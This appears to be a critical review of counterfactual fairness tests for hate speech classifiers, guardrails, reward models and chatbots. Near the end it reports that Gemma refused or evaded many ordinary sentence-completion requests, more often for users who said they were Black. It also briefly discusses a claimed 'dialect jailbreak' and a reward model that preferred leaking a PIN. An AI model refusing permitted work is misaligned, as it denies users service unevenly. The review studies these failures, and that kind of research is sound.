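They then trained BERT classifiers on 27,557 posts from Gab and 10,944 from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of a rate across identity terms, in percentage points. They measured the false positive rate (FPR) on New York Times sentences, which they assumed were free of hate speech. For the second row in each group, they followed Garg and colleagues in pairing all swaps, but only for non-hateful posts.

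| Method | F1 | CTF, template sentences | CTF, stereotypes | Spread of FPR | Spread of true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gab** | | | | | |
| Plain BERT | 73.3 | 1.99 | 2.22 | 6.6 | 38.3 |
| Pairing, all swaps in non-hateful posts | 70.0 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 7.7 | 39.6 |
| Pairing, random words | 66.5 | 1.24 | 0.98 | 2.7 | 41.3 |
| Pairing, GPT-2 filter | 73.3 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 37.5 |
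| **Stormfront** | | | | | |
| Plain BERT | 78.5 | 1.16 | 0.96 | 11.5 | 40.8 |
| Pairing, all swaps in non-hateful posts | 77.6 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 5.0 | 42.5 |
| Pairing, random words | 80.6 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.6 | 43.7 |
| Pairing, GPT-2 filter | 82.0 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 2.0 | 42.8 |

The filter cut CTF on template sentences by more than half on both datasets without lowering F1. The only measure that got worse than plain BERT was the spread of true positive rates on Stormfront, which rose from 40.8 to 42.8, meaning the classifier caught hate speech slightly less evenly across groups. The paper gives no margin of error for this measure, so the increase could be noise.

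In the random-word rows, where the researchers replaced identity terms with arbitrary words, the spread of FPR fell almost as far as with the filter on Gab and further on Stormfront. The filter therefore can't have been necessary for that fairness improvement, though it gave better F1 and CTF.

The results on stereotypes also raise a doubt about the method. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count a lower CTF there as an improvement, but the filter was meant to let a stereotype about one group get a different score when it names another. If the filter had preserved that distinction, we would expect CTF to fall much less on stereotypes than on templates. On Gab it fell by 66% on stereotypes and 56% on templates, so the classifier seems to have evened out its scores in both cases.

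It is unclear what the CTF numbers measure. The main text describes a sum of logit differences, but the appendix describes an average cosine similarity between outputs. One entry is 2.22, which is too high for either cosine similarity (at most 1) or cosine distance (at most 2). The numbers can probably still be used to compare models within the study, but not to compare them with results from other papers.

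### The filter on Dutch posts

At the 2025 workshop, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues applied the GPT-2 filter to Dutch in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*. They wrote a list of 85 Dutch identity terms, including groups that matter more in Dutch debates, such as Moroccans. From 2,649 posts containing such a term, the filter produced 49,104 counterfactuals. They used these to further train a Dutch version of BERT, adding them to the training data instead of using logit pairing.

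For the fairness test, they put all 85 terms into 17 toxic and 17 non-toxic phrases, such as "destroy [term]" and "hug [term]". They computed CTF from the predicted labels instead of the scores, so it is roughly the share of swaps that change the label.

| Measure | Original model | With filtered counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| CTF, average | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| CTF, non-toxic phrases | 0.36 | 0.001 |
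| CTF, toxic phrases | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Difference between groups in the share flagged | 0.38 | 0.06 |

The model became almost perfectly consistent on harmless phrases but less consistent on toxic ones. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic counterfactuals added noise. For example, the filter let through a sentence about "coming out as young", and many swaps were ungrammatical because Dutch adjectives change their endings.

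A simpler explanation is that the new model flags fewer posts of every kind. On real posts, it correctly recognised 83% of the acceptable ones, up from 72%, but only 81% of the offensive ones, down from 91%. A model that rarely flags anything will give harmless phrases the same label whichever group they name, but it will start to miss toxic phrases about some groups before others. That would produce the same pattern even if the model had not learned to treat groups alike.

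The amount of data is another problem, because the filtered set was more than twice as large as any of the study's three alternatives, which made the swaps with a dictionary or a large language model. All three also lowered the average CTF and raised it on toxic phrases. Unlike Dixon and colleagues, Bauer and colleagues did not control for the amount of data, and they acknowledge that extra data may explain part of the gain in performance.

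### Rewriting whole comments

Word swaps miss references that take more than one word. Garg and colleagues point out that the counterpart of "Christians go to church" is "Jews go to temple", and that replacing only the first word gives an odd sentence. Swaps also change words that don't refer to a group. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "white house" becoming "black house". Dorner and colleagues generated more varied pairs with GPT-3 and other models, and crowdworkers agreed that the two versions deserved the same treatment for more than 75% of the pairs. They then trained a classifier on the crowdworkers' answers to filter the remaining pairs for use in logit pairing. This filter relied on human judgement, whereas Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had used GPT-2.

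In the WOAH paper *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues used generated text to test a classifier rather than train one. They started with real news-site comments that mention a group and that at most 10% of annotators had called toxic, so a high toxicity score for one of these comments is probably a false positive. They gave each comment to LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google language model, with an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims".

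The prompt also contained examples of unrelated rewriting tasks, such as making a sentence scarier. Examples about the group itself worked worse because LaMDA copied their content. When one example mentioned a transgender weightlifter from New Zealand, the rewrites of 100 other comments included 31 references to weightlifters.

LaMDA returned up to 16 rewrites per comment. An automatic filter discarded those that shared too little wording or meaning with the original, and a small classifier discarded those that still seemed to mention the group. The pipeline kept the rewrite most similar to the original, and people then rated it on four points:

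- whether it was fluent and consistent
- whether it still referred to the group, openly or indirectly
- whether it deserved the same toxicity label as the original
- how close it was in meaning, from 0 to 4

A good counterfactual had to pass the first three and score at least 2 on the last. Fryer and colleagues compared LaMDA with Polyjuice (an earlier general-purpose rewriting model), deleting listed words, and replacing Muslim terms with Christian ones. All four methods started from the same 200 comments about Islam, but LaMDA and Polyjuice didn't always produce a usable rewrite. The last column gives the average change in Perspective API's toxicity score, for good counterfactuals only.

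| Method | Rewrites rated | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Good | Mean score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | 200 | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| LaMDA | 191 | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% | −0.15 |
| Deletion | 200 | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% | −0.17 |
| Polyjuice | 162 | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% | – |

Of the methods tested, substitution did best on comments about Islam, but Islam may have been an easy case because so many terms have a Christian equivalent, such as "church" for "mosque". In small samples on Judaism, transgender people and sexual orientation, substitution succeeded for 35% to 50% of comments and LaMDA for 36% to 51%. Replacing "transgender athletes" with "cisgender athletes", for example, leaves the sentence about transgender issues, since people rarely use "cisgender athletes" in any other context.

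LaMDA's main weakness was in ranking its rewrites. Across the four topics, 200 of its top-ranked rewrites failed the human check, but for 105 of them, one annotator found a plausible alternative lower in the ranking.

### What the score changes can show

Substitution lowered the toxicity score about half as much as the other two methods did. Fryer and colleagues suggest that Perspective may score all references to religion as similarly toxic, in which case swapping one religion for another would hide the bias. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless comment 0.40 when it mentions Muslims, 0.35 when it mentions Christians and 0.15 when it mentions "people". Swapping only the religions would show the gap of 0.05 between them, but not the penalty of at least 0.20 for mentioning either.

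The results by topic fit this idea. For Islam and Judaism, substitution lowered the score by 0.05 and 0.04, while LaMDA lowered it by 0.15 and 0.11. For sexual orientation and transgender people, substitution lowered it slightly more than LaMDA did. But the averages for substitution come from 7 to 16 comments per topic, which Fryer and colleagues consider too few for firm conclusions.

The main comparison also averages over different comments for each method, because it includes only good counterfactuals. It covers about 169 comments for substitution, 119 for LaMDA and 66 for deletion. Deletion mostly worked on easy sentences, such as those where "Muslim" is a removable adjective, and Perspective may simply react more strongly to the group's name in those sentences. A fair comparison would use only comments for which all the methods succeeded. The paper doesn't report one, though it was feasible,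 since substitution also worked on 98.5% of the comments where deletion did, and LaMDA on 75%.

Three of the authors, all white citizens of Western countries, rated the rewrites. They didn't know which method had produced each one, but they could often have guessed, because the published examples of deletion and substitution are all in lower case, while LaMDA's have normal capitals.

Removing the mention of a group can also change what a comment is about. One of LaMDA's rewrites turned a remark about people being born transgender into one about being born left-handed. Such a rewrite may score lower partly because its topic is less heated. Raters checked that both versions deserved the same label, but two non-toxic comments can still differ in how many readers they would offend. Fryer and colleagues didn't include a control in which comments were rewritten to remove topics unrelated to any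 group, which would show how much a change of topic alone affects the score.

The size of the change gives some reason to suspect bias, but it doesn't show how much of the change is due to bias rather than topic. Perspective's score is supposed to be the probability that a reader would find the comment toxic. At most 10% of annotators had found any of the originals toxic, so accurate scores could have fallen by at most 0.10, but LaMDA's rewrites lowered them by 0.15 on average. If the scores could be read as probabilities, topic couldn't be the whole explanation. However, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score doesn't correspond to any such real-world share, because Jigsaw normalised it on a dataset that was half toxic.

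Nobody will be able to settle this by rerunning the experiment on Perspective, which closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. An exact repeat was already unlikely to be possible, because Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users choose a fixed version. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, cite a case in which rescoring a set of prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%.

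Researchers have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but counterfactual tests need scores for newly written text, which an archive can't provide. They recommend that new projects use models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. Other researchers could then at least rerun the same counterfactual pairs and check the scores.

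## From toxicity classifiers to fairness tests of large language models

Language models now do much of what older toxicity classifiers did. Researchers and platforms use them to label hate speech, developers use them as guardrails, and chatbots answer users directly. Recent fairness tests mostly reuse the counterfactual idea, changing only the group mentioned, the dialect or the user's identity. The workshop's training methods appear less often. None of the studies below uses invariant rationalization, and only one trains a fairer filter.

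### Language models as judges

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* builds directly on the earlier work and cites Garg and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues. It uses HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases for hate speech models. HateCheck has 421 sentence templates that are identical for seven groups, such as women, Muslims and Black people. Another 132 templates exist only for some groups, and 81 of these test reclaimed slurs, which group members use for themselves without hostility.

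Across all of HateCheck, one of the four models tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. The researchers then used only the shared templates and computed an excess error for each group:

excess error of a group = average over templates of (error for that group − mean error for the other six groups)

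The error is 1 if the model gets a sentence wrong and 0 otherwise. For Black people the excess was 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the model's 13 false positives about Black people were sentences with reclaimed slurs, which the shared templates don't include.

The published figures of 13 false positives and a 10.4% rate imply 125 statements. As a rough estimate, the excess errors are consistent only with four or five false positives among the 96 shared templates.

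| Non-hateful statements about Black people | Number | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates shared by all seven groups | 96 | 4 or 5 | 4–5% |
| Other statements, including reclaimed slurs | 29 | 8 or 9 | 28–31% |
| All | 125 | 13 | 10.4% |

An uncontrolled comparison of false positive rates (FPR) does not separate the effect of the group itself on the model's output from the effect of whatever else the test contains about that group. The gap Sap and colleagues found between African American English (AAE) and white-aligned tweets has the same weakness, because the two sets of tweets also differ in topic and vocabulary.

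The uncontrolled rate still matters because people do use reclaimed slurs. But measuring how often a model wrongly flags them requires a realistic sample of posts. HateCheck isn't one, so the 10.4% mostly reflects how many reclaimed slurs its designers included.

The gaps in missed hate remained. On identical templates, the models Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash missed hate against women more often than hate against the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, lowered these gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant. Hy4's gap for immigrants, whom the definition doesn't list, rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

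The models' explanations suggest a reason. Hy4 described "I have so much disdain for these women" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. This kind of contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women. Such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Some of the pairs may also be asymmetric counterfactuals, which Garg and colleagues warned about. "Women like you" can be a complaint about one person, while "trans people like you" draws attention to the identity. This asymmetry doesn't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening".

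A change of script can have a similar effect. Kara-Isitt and colleagues tested five language models on posts in Urdu script and on the models' own English translations of them. The models labelled between 2.4% (GPT-4o) and 9.9% (Qwen-2.5) of the posts as normal in Urdu but flagged them in English. The name of the code repository suggests that the paper was submitted to the 2026 workshop.

This is weaker evidence of missed hate than the HateCheck result, because the measure assumes the English label is correct. The measure also covers only a small part of the inconsistency. GPT-4o changed its label for 18.0% of the posts, so in most of those cases it was either stricter in Urdu or switched between "hate" and "offensive".

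### Guardrails and training-data filters

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrails and four filters that developers use to remove text before training a language model. One of the filters, HateBERT, comes from a 2021 WOAH paper. The test sentences came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The paper gives a total of 308,308 sentences, but its two subsets add up to 329,869.

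The table gives the percentage of sentences flagged, by the group they mention. It leaves out HateBERT, which flagged less than 1% of sentences for every group, and a list of slurs, which flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7%).

| Group mentioned | List of sexual words | Dolma toxicity classifier | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
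| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Non-binary people | 66.9 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Central Americans | 99.3 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
| Western Europeans | 46.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that these systems disproportionately remove mentions of marginalised groups, but two of the three guardrails flagged mentions of non-binary people less often than mentions of men.

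The bigger problem is that these rates cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, and the sentences aren't matched across groups. The word list flags any sentence containing one of its terms, so 99.3% of the Central American sentences contain such a term. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the Central American sentences, possibly because they were sexual, regardless of the nationality they mentioned.

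The same could be true of the transgender sentences. If Qwen3Guard flagged 88.5% of sentences with a listed word and 1.3% of those without, regardless of group, it would flag 43.6% of the cisgender sentences and 68.3% of the transgender ones, as observed. For MD-Judge, rates of 60.5% and 7.1% would also reproduce the whole gap. For Llama Guard, this explanation would account for flagging at most 34.0% of the transgender sentences, less than the observed 38.1%.

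This arithmetic doesn't show that the guardrails are fair, and the word list may count some harmless language about gender as sexual. But the audit can't separate a reaction to the group from a reaction to the rest of the sentence. Swapping the identity terms within each sentence, as in the HateCheck study, would be a better test.

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. These are shares of the flagged sentences, so they aren't false positive rates. The researchers also deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, so they sometimes kept text that a guardrail could reasonably flag as unsafe, such as an advertisement for call girls.

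### Dialect in image filters and reward models

Matched pairs are harder to build for dialect, because people rarely write the same thing in two dialects. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, used GPT-5.4 to translate 2,216 toxic and 2,400 harmless prompts for image generators into five varieties of English, including AAE. They cite Sap and colleagues' work on tweets as evidence of the same bias in text moderation.

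Unfamiliar spelling alone might confuse a filter, so Kim and colleagues added a control. They put random typos into the original prompts until the embedding distance from the originals matched that of the dialect versions. The table shows the results for AAE, with changes in percentage points.

| Filter | Measure | Standard English | Change in AAE | Change with typos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
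| NSFW-T | Harmless prompts flagged | 15.6% | +16.8 | 0.0 | +16.8 |
| LatentGuard | Harmless prompts flagged | 3.8% | +4.3 | +3.1 | +1.2 |
| LatentGuard | Toxic prompts flagged | 37.3% | +15.1 | −3.6 | +18.8 |
| OpenAI moderation service | Toxic prompts flagged | 30.0% | −3.1 | −1.2 | −2.0 |

Typos had no effect on NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier, so unfamiliar spelling can't explain why its false positive rate doubled. For LatentGuard, typos account for most of the increase on harmless prompts. LatentGuard missed fewer toxic prompts in AAE. Kim and colleagues describe its higher flagging rate on these prompts as over-flagging, but flagging a toxic prompt is correct. OpenAI's service missed somewhat more toxic prompts in AAE.

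The control can't rule out that the translation added suspicious words. In one example, GPT-5.4 turned "unmade bed" into "unmade bed all messed up". Kim and colleagues translated the dialect prompts back into Standard English and found almost no change in toxicity or meaning, which is reassuring. However, the largest increase in false positives, 28.2 points for Chicano English, came from the translations with the lowest embedding similarity to the originals. Their average similarity was 0.61, compared with 0.56 for two different harmless prompts from the same category.

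Kim and colleagues then retrained the NSFW-T architecture on their own prompts, varying the share in Standard English while keeping the total fixed. Besides ordinary training, they tried sampling equally from each combination of dialect and label. They also tried GroupDRO, which adds a loss that concentrates on the group with the worst errors. GroupDRO loosely resembles invariant rationalization because both use data divided into groups, but GroupDRO doesn't hide any words. The table gives the average gap in FPR between the dialects and Standard English, in percentage points.

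| Standard English share of training data | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.47 | – | – |
| 99.5% | 5.24 | 3.00 | 2.93 |
| 99.0% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

They attribute most of GroupDRO's benefit to balanced sampling. That is plausible, but the standard deviations across ten runs are between 5.6 and 6.8 points, so even the drop from 5.24 to 3.00 could be due to chance.

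The more convincing result is that, with every method, the gap almost vanished once 1% of the training data was in dialect, which is only about 40 prompts by the paper's description of the training set. The gap is unlikely to close as easily on real posts, because the same model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing. Xia and colleagues had far more AAE tweets, but annotators had marked nearly all of them as toxic.

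Bias against a dialect can also enter a chatbot through its reward model, which scores possible answers during training so that the chatbot learns to produce high-scoring ones. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models. Maarten Sap is a co-author, and the paper cites both his 2019 study and the one by Davidson and colleagues.

They used a rule-based program to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into AAE. They then checked how often each model gave the better answer a higher score. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model scored a refusal higher when the user asked for a partner's phone PIN in mainstream English, but scored the answer that gave away a PIN higher when the prompt and both answers were in AAE.

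The models also gave the AAE versions of answers lower scores, but this may partly reflect clumsy translation. AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of text from one of the translation tools at 3.01 out of 5, and the study has no typo control. On 2,365 pairs with AAE written or spoken by people, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher and nine scored the AAE version higher. This test is also flawed because the models had to score the texts without a prompt.

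Mire and colleagues also found that the models preferred mainstream answers even to AAE prompts. Whether this is a mistake depends on what users want. The paper cites a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot using AAE as less trustworthy than one using standard English.

### Answers to users

The false positive rate and counterfactual token fairness (CTF) both rely on a classifier producing one label or score. A chatbot's answer is free text, and many answers can be acceptable. The same request can also produce a different answer each time, so comparing a single pair of answers shows little. Researchers therefore have to compare many answers and decide which differences count as harmful.

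OpenAI researchers proposed one way to do this in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). They took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. Alex Beutel also co-authored the earlier papers by Garg and colleagues and by Fryer and colleagues, which changed whom a text was about rather than who was asking. The OpenAI paper cites neither, so the shared author is the only direct link.

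In one example, a user asked for project ideas for "ECE", and ChatGPT suggested either education or engineering projects. Suggesting education to a woman and engineering to a man fits a stereotype, but it can also happen by chance. If both get each answer half the time, 25% of random pairs fit the stereotype and 25% reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one from the other:

net stereotype rate = P(pair fits the stereotype) − P(pair reverses it)

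The result here is zero, as it should be. GPT-4o judged the pairs without being told which answer went to which user. On random English messages, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for all six models tested. It was higher for open-ended tasks, reaching more than 2% for stories by GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a separate comparison of four models, rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning than before.

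These rates are only as accurate as the judge's ratings. GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with people's for gender (0.86), but less well for Black–White (0.67) and Hispanic–White (0.34) comparisons. Llama and Claude models didn't agree with people substantially better overall. Name-swapping also misses any bias caused by how people write, just as identity-term swaps miss bias against AAE.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested stated identity and dialect in the same experiment. They asked two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia. In some versions the user said they were Black, White or Singaporean, while in others the instruction was in AAE or Singlish (Singaporean English) and gave no biography. The paper cites Mire and colleagues but not the workshop papers discussed here, so its resemblance to the older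 counterfactual tests doesn't show that those tests influenced it.

Qwen never refused. Haq and Saldías count 1,743 refusals by Gemma, but only 38 were explicit. In the other 1,705 cases, Gemma evaded the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt. The last column below is approximate, and the row for White and Singaporean users was calculated by subtraction from the published total.

| How the user signalled identity | Evasions by Gemma | Share of responses |
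|---|---|---|
| Said they were Black | 630 | 28% |
| Said they were White or Singaporean (two conditions together) | 848 | 19% |
| No biography, Standard English | 95 | 4% |
| No biography, AAE | 116 | 5% |
| No biography, Singlish | 16 | 1% |

The comparison between stated identities is a proper counterfactual because only one word changes. After controlling for the prompt, saying "Black" instead of "White" raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points.

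Haq and Saldías also report a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect lowers refusals to almost zero. The counts don't support this for AAE. Gemma evaded slightly more requests in AAE than in Standard English without a biography, so most of the apparent drop comes from leaving out the biography. Singlish had fewer evasions than that same Standard English baseline, but the study used only one wording of the instruction for each dialect.

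To judge the content, they measured how similar each answer was to the Wikipedia text and how negatively it portrayed people compared with that text. The differences between groups of users were small. For example, on the second measure, which compares probabilities between 0 and 1, answers to users who said they were Black were 0.005 less negative than answers to users who said they were White.

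It is also unclear which answers are better when they differ between users. For a prompt about the politician Jesse Jackson Jr., answers to users who stated a Black or Singaporean identity were mostly vague about his "legal trouble", while answers to users who wrote in dialect mentioned his conviction and prison sentence. The latter are more negative but also more informative.
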